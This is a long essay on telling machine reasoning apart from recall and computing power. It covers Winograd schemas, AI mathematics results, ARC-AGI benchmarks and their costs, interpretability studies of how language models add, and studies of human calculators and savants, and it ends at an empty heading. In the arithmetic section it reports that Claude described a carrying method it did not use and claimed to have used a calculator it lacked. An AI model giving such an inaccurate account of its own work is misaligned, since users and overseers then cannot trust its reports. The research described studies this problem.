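Hector Levesque looked for questions that a machine could not answer by looking up text. In his 2013 lecture *On Our Best Behaviour*, he asked whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase. Hardly anyone had written about this, so there was no page to retrieve. People can work out that a crocodile could not, because its legs are too short to jump the hedges.

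Levesque saw that a program might still cheat by answering "no" whenever it found no text that mentioned such a thing. It would be right about crocodiles, but it would also answer "no" for a gazelle, which could probably clear the hedges easily, so a tester has to ask both questions. The crocodile question also no longer works as a test, because so many people have discussed it since 2013 that a search engine can find the answer.

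Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern also designed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test made of paired sentences and named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. A typical sentence says that a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because it is too big, and the program has to decide what "it" refers to. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Because the two sentences are otherwise identical, counting which words tend to occur together should not help much. A program that guesses will get half the answers right.

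The best program in a 2016 contest got 58% right. By 2019, language models with extra training on similar sentences scored over 90%. They could not have done this by looking up the sentences, because the test avoided sentences that a search would find. The models may still have used regularities that Levesque had not foreseen, but they had acquired something that Watson's designers had to build by hand and that a plain search engine lacks.

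### When search engines began to write

Search engines now use language models to write answers. Google's *AI Overviews* appear above the usual links, and its *AI Mode* is conversational. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the company's description of the process. The ordinary search engine first retrieves and ranks pages, and the system passes extracts from them to the language model. The model may trigger further searches before writing a response from the results, and the system then adds links to supporting pages.

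Choosing the further searches is the step that least resembles retrieval. In an example from Google, someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model searches for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them, splitting the problem into parts the person did not mention. In 2025, Google's *AI in Search* introduced a more thorough version, which can run hundreds of searches and reason across the results. The announcement's subtitle, "Going beyond information to intelligence", is advertising, but it places the boundary roughly where ordinary usage does.

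A written answer contains claims of its own, unlike a list of links. If the model misreads a page about herbicides, the error is the system's, not the page author's. The system can also combine two pages to produce a conclusion that neither contains, such as a composer's age at a first performance. The index, matching and ranking work as they did before, so any new claim to intelligence has to be based on the added model.

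Most people still use the older kind of search. Goodwin (2026) reports in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* that AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of searches in October data from the analytics company Similarweb, though average prompts per session had more than doubled since January.

### Mathematics in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The organisers already knew the solutions to those problems, but a year later AI systems were solving problems that no mathematician had been able to solve. They solved some by methods close to plain search and others by proof.

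Elliptic curves provide an example of search. The curve y<sup>2</sup> = x<sup>3</sup> − 2 has the solution x = 3, y = 5, because 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent at that point meets the curve again at x = 1.29, y = 0.383, which is another solution in fractions. Steps like this one produce infinitely many more. The curve has rank 1 because all its solutions in fractions come from a single starting point. A curve of rank 32 needs 32 independent starting points.

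Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank for an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32, as *Quanta Magazine* reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, and finding record-breaking curves cannot settle the question, because each one only rules out limits below its own rank.

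The local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991, concerns how sharply waves can focus. It covers all waves of a certain kind, so no collection of examples could prove it. OpenAI's models found a proof on 18 October 2026, and by the next day there was a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The company published both that month in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The result also implies, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle in all directions. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

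Finding a proof is also a problem search in Newell and Simon's sense, but the possibilities multiply with every step, so speed alone is not enough. A system that finds a long proof must have chosen most of its steps well, even if many of its attempts failed.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten advances on long-standing open problems. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes the company's estimate that customers would pay about $2,000 for the text its model generated to find the solutions. That figure excludes training, which accounts for most of the scale, as it did with AlphaZero.

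*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, posted by djbinder on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, tested whether computers do best at finding counterexamples, since a fast machine can examine many cases and needs only one to refute a conjecture. The post ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

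The suspicion therefore looks wrong, at least for well-known problems. The comparison is rough, because a counterexample can take great ingenuity to construct and a proof can be routine. Often-mentioned problems are also not necessarily difficult or important. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, thinks AI has probably accelerated mathematical discovery but finds the value of the additional work hard to measure. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes the results as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research, and adds that some results matter much more than others.

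Mathematics also suits machines unusually well. Mukunda (2026) observes in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that AI has advanced most in fields with plenty of data, rapid feedback and clear right and wrong answers. A proof checker rejects a bad step at once, whereas a cancer trial may take years. Success in mathematics therefore supports only limited conclusions about other subjects, but it is hardly less impressive for that, because human mathematicians have had the same clear answers to aim at for centuries.

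The mathematician Terence Tao proposed the name "artificial general cleverness" for what such systems have, meaning the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by more or less improvised means. In December 2025 he wrote that this was becoming a reality, but that genuine artificial general intelligence was probably beyond the reach of current tools. The means might be random, rely on brute force or come from tricks in the training data, and they become far more useful when strict checks remove the errors. He noted that cleverness and intelligence tend to go together in people but are much more separate in AI tools. He compared the disappointment some people feel to that of learning how a magic trick works.

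Tao's distinction works fairly well for older machines. Deep Blue was clever at one thing, and a calculator isn't clever at all because it makes no choices. The distinction is harder to apply to a machine that proves the local smoothing conjecture. Mathematicians also adapt known tricks and try many approaches that fail, so neither habit shows that the machine lacks intelligence. Tao would need to identify something else the process lacks, and he was writing before the results of 2026.

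More recently, in September 2026, Tao warned that AI is using up mathematics' supply of "good, fruitful open problems" as if it were mining them (Willison, 2026). His warning assumes that good problems are now harder to find than to solve. Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem, he wrote, can set off a huge AI effort to solve it before the original project has time to develop. Researchers may respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves.

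## Experiments that try to separate reasoning from recall and computing power

A machine that proves a new theorem cannot have looked up the proof, but most achievements are harder to interpret. A high score can come from reasoning, from recalling similar questions or from trying many possibilities quickly, and tests written for people do not distinguish well between these. Two Australian researchers demonstrated this in 2003 with a short program that took IQ tests.

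### An average IQ in 960 lines

*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program with about 960 lines of code. It averaged 96 on twelve tests, close to the human average of about 100. On eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, it scored between 95 and 112.5.

The program looked for key words in each question. If a question contained "which" and "number", for example, the program treated it as a number series and checked whether the numbers rose by equal steps, grew by a constant factor or followed one of a few other patterns common in such tests. It solved word puzzles by brute force, searching a word list. Given "wi" and "nt", it searched until it found letters that complete the first word and begin the second, such as "re", which makes "wire" and "rent".

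The program had no method for several other common types of question, including picture puzzles, compass directions and finding the odd one out. A small change of wording could make it fail, and people had to rewrite most of the questions before typing them in. When it could not process a multiple-choice question, Sanghi and Dowe gave it the average mark for guessing. It did badly on tests that relied on language and general knowledge, and its lowest score was 59.

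A person who scores 96 can usually also follow a recipe, ask the way to a station and explain a joke, but this program had only the skills its authors built in.

In 2011 Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, offered to have a set of IQ tests written for a computer and doubted that anyone would take up the challenge soon. Dowe and Hernandez Orallo (2012) replied in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* that a program far smaller than Deep Blue or Watson had already succeeded on IQ tests. Its success was a reason to distrust the tests, at least for machines. Sanghi and Dowe had already pointed out one weakness, which is that the questions on an IQ test don't depend on earlier answers, whereas an interrogator in the Turing test can follow up a suspicious reply.

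### Puzzles with a new rule each time

In 2019, François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, published a test now called ARC-AGI-1. Programmers cannot prepare a program for it by supplying a list of key words. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one "before" and one "after", and the solver has to work out the rule that connects them and apply it to a new grid. Vakde explains in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that each puzzle uses a different rule, though the rules share some basic concepts.

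In the first pair of an invented example, a red square above a grey line moves down until it touches the line. In the second pair, a green bar to the left of a grey line moves right until it touches the line. The new grid has a blue square below a grey line, and most people would move the square up. The rule "move down" fits the first pair but not the second, and neither pair shows anything moving up, so the solver needs the idea of moving towards the line.

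Language models that answer immediately still did poorly on this version in March 2026, despite all the text they had learned from. Scores rose when developers trained models to write out their reasoning before answering, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3. This suggests recall alone was not enough, though writing out reasoning also uses more computing power.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a yearly contest, has since introduced two harder versions.

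| Version | Task | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Grid puzzles | About 85% | Over 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Harder grid puzzles | About 60% on average | 24% in the 2025 contest, 91% in the 2026 contest |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Games without instructions | People can solve every game | 81% to 100%, depending on the set-up |

According to ARC Prize, the winner of the 2025 contest solved 24% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at 20 cents per puzzle. A year later, four teams passed 85%, and Yi-Chia Chen's system won with 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The system ran offline on hidden puzzles, so it could not look up their answers.

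*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one strong system in that contest. Frieder had copies of a language model write small programs to turn each "before" grid into its "after" grid, test them on the examples and revise them. The system scored 87% on the public leaderboard. This is problem search as Newell and Simon described it, but the model proposes likely programs instead of trying all of them. The whole run took twelve hours on four graphics chips, or about three minutes per puzzle if it covered the contest's 240 puzzles.

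### What a solution costs

ARC Prize publishes the cost of each result beside the score. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* page says that intelligence includes solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources". Legg and Hutter deliberately left this kind of efficiency out of their definition of intelligence.

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program they built with no neural network. It searches for short rules and uses built-in pattern detectors to guide the search. It solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each, less than 1/5,000 of what the 2025 winner spent per puzzle. Cost means little without the score, however, because a pocket calculator would cost even less to run and would solve none of the puzzles.

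Vakde trained a small network from scratch on a single graphics card in an hour and a half. It solved 44% of a set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles for a total of 67 cents, but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Some large language models do much better, but their cost per puzzle excludes their expensive earlier training.

### Games that count moves

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with simple games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and even the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people. To set the human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

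Counting actions is a good way to separate learning efficiency from raw speed. A fast computer can do any amount of calculation between moves without penalty, but each move it tries at random counts against it. ARC Prize expected action efficiency to remain a weakness of AI systems even after they could finish the games.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored up to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, as ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At its highest effort setting, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes in a compact code, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next.

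The model used few moves, but its 99.9% run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed, so the same sum would have bought more than 1,000 human attempts. Most of a player's fee pays for time. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a brain uses during one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

The score also depended heavily on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard set-up, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The higher score came from a set-up that also preserved its unseen reasoning between moves. Constantin (2026) concluded from this, in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, that the software was responsible for the higher score. She also reported that ARC Prize revised five of its figures after publishing them.

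Her conclusion goes too far, because preserving a model's reasoning does not tell it the rules of any game. A person who forgot the reason for every move and had only brief notes would play worse too. OpenAI had noticed the same effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. By December, according to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with its reasoning preserved and 70.3% on the standard set-up, where Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%.

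These results are strong evidence that the models do more than recall answers, since the scored games were not public, but weaker evidence about general competence. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but not proof of artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of language models, agrees in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), where he calls the system impressive but writes that nobody knows how robust its ability is.

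Developers can also train systems on thousands of similar puzzles, and Chollet warned that enough practice data can "buy" skill. The ARC-AGI-2 scores may therefore partly reflect familiarity with the format, even though the rules in the hidden puzzles were new.

### Asking an easy question again

A system that has a method for a kind of question should get it right every time, even when the names change. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) applied this idea in *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three variants that need the same skill.

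The researchers put each question to a model six times. They then calculated the chance that four answers picked at random from the six would all be right:

- With six right answers, the chance is 1.
- With five, it is 5/15, or one third, because only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four answers avoid the wrong one.
- With four, it is 1/15.
- With three or fewer, it is 0.

The score for the family is the product of the results for its four questions. If a model answers three of them correctly every time and the fourth correctly five times out of six, it gives 23 right answers out of 24, or 96%, but scores only one third.

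This strict scoring separated models with similar single-try accuracy. The five best of the 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be consistent. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest strict score, 92.4%. With its single-try accuracy of 97.8%, it would have scored only about 70% if its errors had fallen at random. Most of its errors therefore came from a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time.

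The clearest sign of recall was when a model answered the familiar version of a question. For example, it might give the textbook solution to a well-known riddle even though the researchers had changed the detail that solution depended on. These errors, together with cases where a model accepted a false premise, made up 8% of the wrong answers. Visual errors, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, made up 73%. A language model sorted the errors, so the percentages are approximate, but a second model gave nearly the same figure for visual errors.

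Extra computing helped with some kinds of question much more than others. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, its consistency score rose from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on vision questions. More steps help a model check a calculation, but they cannot help much if the model has misread the picture.

The questions are not typical of everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one model had answered wrongly. Their test measures weak spots, so a low score does not mean that a model often fails at simple tasks. Consistency alone is also not a sign of intelligence, since a pocket calculator given 36 + 59 sixteen times will display 95 every time.

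### How a language model adds

A system's answers do not always show whether it reasoned or remembered, so some researchers examine what happens inside language models as they produce answers. Addition suits this approach because the obvious possibilities are easy to tell apart. A model might have memorised sums from its training text or learned the school method of carrying digits.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that four language models did arithmetic neither by following a general algorithm nor by recalling memorized answers. The models had to answer problems such as 226 − 68 immediately, without writing out any steps. To find out which parts of a model mattered, the researchers replaced one part's activity with its activity during another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much the prediction changed. In the model they studied most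 closely, the parts they identified accounted for 96% of its performance on such problems. The answer came mainly from about 200 artificial neurons in each of the later layers.

Each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern. One responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond, for example, when the first number is even or when the answer has a certain last digit. Many of them raise the score of 158 a little, and the model gives the answer with the highest score.

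Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". To test whether the model depended on it, they switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fitted the pattern, and by less on other problems. The remaining neurons still supported the right answer, so accuracy did not fall further. The model's heuristics are not fully reliable even for numbers below 1,000, whereas the column method taught to pupils always works if they make no slips.

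The next year, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two paths that work at the same time:

- One path makes a rough estimate. Something near 36 plus something near 60 makes something near 92.
- The other path works out only the last digit. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 makes a number ending in 5.

The model then combines the results. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92. The second path relies on a small table of one-digit sums, like the one children memorize. So the method involves recall, but the model has not simply stored the fact that 36 + 59 = 95.

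The same part of the model is also active when the text doesn't pose an arithmetic problem. One text cited volume 36 of an academic journal that began around 1960, and the model correctly predicted that the volume came out in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the part that handles 6 + 9 with the part for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

When asked how it got 95, Claude said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers found no sign that it had used this textbook method. Its explanation probably differed from its actual method because it learned to explain addition from people's explanations but learned to add in a separate process. Claude also claimed to have used a calculator to find the cosine of 23,423, but it had no calculator, and the trace suggested that it had guessed.

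Because a model can give a false account of its own reasoning, its description is poor evidence of how it reached an answer. The model may still have been thinking, since people who see at once that 6 + 9 is 15 cannot describe what their brains did either. The traces are limited too, because the researchers study a more readable substitute for the model, which gives the same output as the original only about half the time.

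### Waves and lost carries

Later studies explain how a network might represent both a number's rough size and its exact last digit. On a clock face with ten hours, a hand that moves forward 6 hours from 0 and then 9 more ends at 5, which is the last digit of 15 but doesn't show the number's size. *Close enough?* (2026) describes research showing that language models represent numbers with repeating waves, which can work like such clocks. Waves that repeat quickly record remainders, and slow waves record approximate size. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), different language models learn similar wave patterns, so the patterns are not unique to Claude.

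*The Shape of Addition* (2026) examined wrong digits in a model's answers to longer sums, which require carrying, and traced most of them to carry errors. If a digit was 1 too low, the model had lost a carry, and if it was 1 too high, the model had added an unneeded one. One explanation is that a model represents the carry as a continuous quantity, so a small disturbance can push it over the boundary between two digits. A calculator avoids this problem because its carry can only be 0 or 1.

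Neural networks can learn a more systematic method. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small network trained on multiplication formed an explicit representation of the carry when its training problems had a suitable format. The paper suggests that large language models lack such a representation because their training text never required them to carry systematically.

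### Whether the model or the calculator is closer to thinking

A calculator's circuit adds digits column by column and carries, much as a pupil does on paper, while Claude combines an estimate with a last digit, which is closer to what many people do in their heads. Resemblance to human methods therefore does not favour either one.

The calculator does better by Levesque's standard for adding, which requires a method that extends to longer numbers, because the models' patterns work less well as the numbers grow. The models do better by Chollet's standard because they acquired their method in training, though from far more text than any child reads. Psychologism does not settle the matter, because the models' bag of heuristics is not clearly among the few processes that Block ruled out.

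The bigger difference is that Claude has to recognise that a journal reference or a column of business costs calls for addition, and which numbers to add. A calculator's user makes these decisions for it. Researchers at Anthropic observed that Claude made these decisions in many contexts, but left how it does so for future work.

Developers now often give language models a calculator or let them write and run code. A calculator adds two numbers using a tiny fraction of the operations a large model needs to produce a single word, and it makes no carrying errors. De Prony divided the work on his tables in a similar way.

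Giving a model a calculator makes its arithmetic more accurate but doesn't show that it reasons better. If a model uses a calculator to multiply two 20-digit numbers, the correct product is not evidence of the model's ability, though choosing the right calculation and noticing an absurd result still would be. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a set-up that let it run code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote programs to find a route and predict the patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize credits such results to the model and its tools together. Kelly and colleagues avoided the question of how much to credit the tools by not allowing the models or the people they tested to use any.

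### Mitchell's "alien intelligence"

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that researchers still lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she calls AI an "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms. She proposes adapting the methods psychologists use to study babies and animals, neither of whom can explain how they solve a problem.

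One of her warnings comes from Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a hoof. Several experts found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask questions whose answers they did not know, and Hans usually failed. He had been watching for slight, unintended movements that questioners made when he reached the right number. More correct answers to ordinary questions would never have revealed this. Anyone who found Berkeley's adding horse would first need to test it as Pfungst tested Hans.

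A common reply is that people would fail many of the tests that critics set for machines, and there is good evidence for this. Kelly and colleagues removed questions that too many people got wrong, yet people still answered only 91% of the remaining original questions correctly. Three out of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened, so people too can answer a familiar question instead of the one they were asked. People might also have been inconsistent, but the researchers did not ask them each question several times. On personality questionnaires, where no answer is wrong, people give the same answer to a repeated question only about 73% of the time, according to *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026). Among the language models in that study, Qwen did so 54% of the time and Gemma 99%.

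People also make occasional silly mistakes, so the reply is right that such mistakes cannot prove that a system does not reason. But it does not answer Mitchell's main point, because a test like Pfungst's is meant to find out where correct answers come from. A child who can add will still get the sum right when the questioner does not know the answer.

People and models also tend to fail at different things. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, people did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. People did well at counting objects and reading text in pictures, where the models were weak. Solving a difficult logic problem is therefore good evidence that a person can count the mugs on a table, but not that a language model can.

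## Fast calculators, quick reactions and internet search: studies of people

People who are good at one mental task usually have at least some skill at others, which is why a child who does sums quickly seems bright. If calculating speed can be separate from intelligence in people too, this is most likely to show in those who calculate far faster than everyone around them.

### A stage calculator and four cashiers

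Jacques Inaudi earned his living in the 1890s by doing sums on stage. Alfred Binet, the French psychologist who later helped devise the first widely used intelligence test, timed him in the laboratory. *Psychologie des grands calculateurs et joueurs d'échecs* (Binet, 1894) compares him with students and with four cashiers from the Bon Marché, a Paris department store, who had calculated for a living for about 14 years.

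In one task, they had to add the same number to each of twenty digits on a sheet. Adding 5 to all twenty took Inaudi 13.5 seconds, two of the cashiers 8 and 11 seconds, and three students 20 to 25 seconds. When the number was 2,477, Inaudi took 17 seconds, the cashiers 19 and 21.5, and the students 40 to 50. The best cashier also beat him at small multiplications, taking 4 seconds on one that took Inaudi 6.4.

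Inaudi's advantage was with large numbers. He multiplied 32,978 by 62,834 in 40 seconds, whereas no cashier could multiply two four-digit numbers mentally, even with both in view, because they forgot the partial results. Inaudi could repeat 24 digits after hearing them once, while the cashiers could repeat seven to ten. Binet concluded that memory, not speed, distinguishes great mental calculators. But even Inaudi's memory was narrow, since he was poor at remembering letters.

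Some of Inaudi's speed was an illusion. He once gave the number of seconds in 39 years, 3 months and 12 hours only 3 seconds after Binet finished the question, but Binet had read it slowly and Inaudi had started calculating before the end. He also knew the number of seconds in a day, a month and a year by heart. When Binet asked him to suppose that days had 23 hours and hours had 50 minutes, he said he would need longer.

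Binet wrote that people who remained calculators all their lives often had mediocre intelligence. He mentions Zacharias Dase, who reportedly multiplied two eight-digit numbers in 54 seconds but could not learn the simplest theorem in geometry. This is weak evidence, because Binet took such stories from earlier writers and nobody had a standard test of intelligence in 1894. Binet also mentions George Bidder, a calculating prodigy who became a leading engineer. The mathematician Gaston Darboux, who examined Inaudi for the French Academy of Sciences, found him intelligent and regretted that Inaudi had not had a good teacher as a boy.

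### Shakuntala Devi's ordinary reactions

Shakuntala Devi, an Indian performer who never went to school, multiplied two 13-digit numbers in 28 seconds in 1980. The school method takes 169 single-digit multiplications, so she would have had to do about six a second, plus the additions. She probably worked with larger blocks of digits instead. The intelligence researcher Arthur Jensen tested her in 1988 and published the results in 1990. *Who Was Shakuntala Devi?* (Warne, 2026), published on the website of a company that sells an IQ test, describes Jensen's tests.

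Jensen gave her problems such as the cube root of 61,629,875, which is 395. She took 6 seconds on average to find a cube root. This speed is less surprising if the answer is a whole number. A whole-number cube that ends in 5 has a root that ends in 5, and this one lies between the cubes of 390 and 400 (about 59.3 million and 64 million), so its root must be 395.

She also found the seventh root of 170,859,375, which is 15. The shortcut works even better here. The seventh power of 10 is 10 million and that of 20 is 1.28 billion, so the root lies between 10 and 20, and 15 is the only whole number in that range ending in 5. Darboux had already remarked in his report on Inaudi that higher roots are easier, which people who marvel at them do not always realise.

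Jensen also measured how fast Devi reacted to simple signals. Her times were in the normal range for college students and older adults. She could repeat more digits than most people, which Jensen attributed to her knowledge of numbers. He concluded that her skill depended largely on a large store of facts and procedures that she could retrieve automatically, "rather than on any unusual basic capacities". He thought the motivation to practise for decades probably mattered more than general intelligence or basic mental speed.

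Inaudi, by contrast, reacted to a sound in 0.086 seconds on average, compared with about 0.12 for trained subjects. Binet attributed this speed partly to Inaudi's attention. Inaudi was probably also anticipating some of the signals, since athletics officials treat a sprinter's reaction of less than 0.1 seconds as a false start. Devi's results show that a great calculator does not need unusually fast reactions, but they are weaker evidence about intelligence because nobody has published an IQ score for her.

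### Savants who find prime numbers

Savants are people with a low IQ or a developmental condition, often autism, who have one striking ability. They provide more direct evidence about intelligence because psychologists have given many of them general tests.

One savant, an autistic young man whom researchers call Michael, could recognise prime numbers, which are whole numbers above 1 divisible only by 1 and themselves. Hermelin and O'Connor, in *Factors and primes* (1990), compared him with a man without autism. The two made similar errors and used similar strategies, but worked at very different speeds. According to *Are prime numbers special?*, a later review, Michael was right 70% of the time with numbers above 10,000, while the other man, who had mathematical training, was right 40% of the time and answered more slowly.

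Michael could have memorised a list of primes or worked each one out. Testing whether 991 is prime takes at most 11 divisions, by the primes from 2 to 31, because any factor above 31 would be paired with one below 31. Someone who divides by 3, 7, 11 and so on can reject 993 at once, since it is 3 × 331, but takes much longer to reject 899, which is 29 × 31. Recalling a memorised list would not produce this difference in time.

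Anderson, O'Connor and Hermelin (1998), in *A specific calculating ability*, timed how long mathematics students took to divide by different primes and used the results to predict how long each number should take. The predictions fitted both Michael's and the students' times well, but a simulation of recall did not. Michael was therefore using a method, as a calculator does, rather than recalling answers.

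Yamaguchi (2009), in *Savant syndrome and prime numbers*, thinks there is little mystery about this. The largest number in the 1998 experiment was 993, and the last digit shows whether a number is divisible by 2 or 5, so testing whether it is prime takes at most nine more divisions. Yamaguchi is more doubtful about neurologist Oliver Sacks's famous 1985 report that autistic twins exchanged enormous primes for fun. Sacks said he had checked primes of up to ten digits in a book, but no book could list them all. He later said that he no longer had the book and that it might have stopped at eight digits.

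Michael's overall IQ was low, but his abilities varied widely, and calculation was not his only strength. Anderson and colleagues also measured his inspection time, the shortest glimpse of a simple figure that a person needs to judge it correctly, and found it far better than expected from his IQ. Welling (1994), in *Prime Number Identification in Idiots Savants*, notes that he also scored highly on Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning about abstract patterns.

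Many savants calculate dates instead of primes, and regularities reduce the work here too. For example, 1 March and 1 November always fall on the same weekday because they are 35 weeks apart. In *Savant Talent*, Pring describes one savant who needed 10 seconds to find the weekday of 1 April 1850. She suggests that savants absorb such regularities through long exposure to dates, without learning a formula, and that practice is necessary but not sufficient. Other psychologists think interest and practice explain nearly all of the skill.

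Learning speed is evidence against the view that practice is enough. Pring and Hermelin describe Christopher, a savant who knew many languages. When researchers taught him Berber, which was new to him, he learned its vocabulary and word forms much faster than ordinary learners. In the terms used earlier, he had high learning efficiency in one field.

Some people with the same skill also have very high test scores. *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator* describes a man with postgraduate training in mathematics and computer science who could name the weekdays of 93 dates in a minute. He scored far above average on a test similar to Progressive Matrices and could explain his method, which took about four additions and three divisions per date. A tester who saw only the correct weekdays could not tell whether they came from him or from a savant with a low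 IQ.

### Reaction times and intelligence tests

Prodigies and savants are rare, so they cannot show how mental speed and intelligence are related in most people. Psychologists study that by giving large groups both speed tests and intelligence tests.

In a simple reaction-time test, a person presses a button as soon as a light comes on. In a choice test, there are several lights, each with its own button. An inspection-time test flashes two lines of different lengths and then covers them with another pattern. The person says which line was longer, and the tester shortens the flash until the answers become unreliable. Because the person can take as long as they like to answer, the result does not depend on how quickly they can move a finger.

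Sheppard and Vernon (2008), in *Intelligence and speed of information-processing*, reviewed 172 studies with 53,542 participants. The average correlation with general intelligence was −0.22 for simple reaction time and about −0.4 for reaction time when choosing between eight signals. The correlations are negative because people with shorter reaction times tend to score higher on intelligence tests. A correlation of 0 would mean no such tendency, and −1 would mean that one result predicted the other perfectly.

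A correlation of −0.22 is weak. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 57% of people who react faster than average also have above-average intelligence scores. The true relationship may be stronger, because many studies tested only students, whose scores vary less than the general population's. The Psychologist reports a correlation of −0.49 for a four-choice test in a representative sample of 55-year-olds. At that level, the 57% would rise to about 66%, so many quick people would still have below-average scores and many slow people above-average ones.

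The correlation could arise in several ways:

- Fast mental steps might make reasoning better, for example by letting a person finish a line of thought before forgetting how it began.
- People whose attention wanders might react slowly and also make more mistakes on intelligence tests.
- Good health might improve both results.
- Many intelligence tests have time limits, so quick people might gain marks without reasoning any better.

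Mashburn and colleagues (2023) describe growing disagreement between researchers who favour speed as the explanation and those who favour attention. Raw speed alone is hard to reconcile with the stronger correlations for tests with more choices, since a simple reaction should measure speed at least as directly. But the stronger correlations don't prove that attention is the cause, because choosing between eight lights also takes more mental steps, and small differences in the speed of each step would add up.

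Intelligence tests measure speed as one ability among several. In the fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard test, two of the ten core parts measure processing speed. In one, the person has two minutes to copy as many symbols as possible, using a key that pairs each symbol with a digit. Mental arithmetic is a separate part that counts towards the working memory score, much as Binet's results would suggest. Outstanding speed alone is therefore not enough for a high total, which a person of average speed can still get.

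### Why one skill predicts another in people

Psychologists have repeatedly found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have as little in common as vocabulary and pattern puzzles. Possible reasons are that the tests draw on the same brain processes and that good schooling, health and concentration can raise many scores at once. Savants are only partial exceptions, since Pring notes that those with higher IQs performed better in several studies.

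Training one skill does not necessarily improve others. Years at the till had made Binet's cashiers nearly as fast as Inaudi, or faster, but their memory for digits was about normal. A skill that someone has practised intensively is weaker evidence of their other abilities, because the practice may explain it. A teacher would be more impressed by a quick answer from a child who had never seen that kind of problem than from one who had practised it every evening.

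A calculator is the extreme case because its skill is built in and does not come from schooling, concentration or a general ability to learn. It lacks the causes that link abilities in people, so the correlation between people's abilities does not apply to it.

A language model's success at one task is better evidence of its other abilities than a calculator's correct sum is, because broad training can improve many of a model's abilities together, as it did between GPT-4 and GPT-5. But the abilities that go together in a model may differ from those that go together in people, as with the models that reasoned well but miscounted mugs.

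### Mistaking the internet's knowledge for one's own

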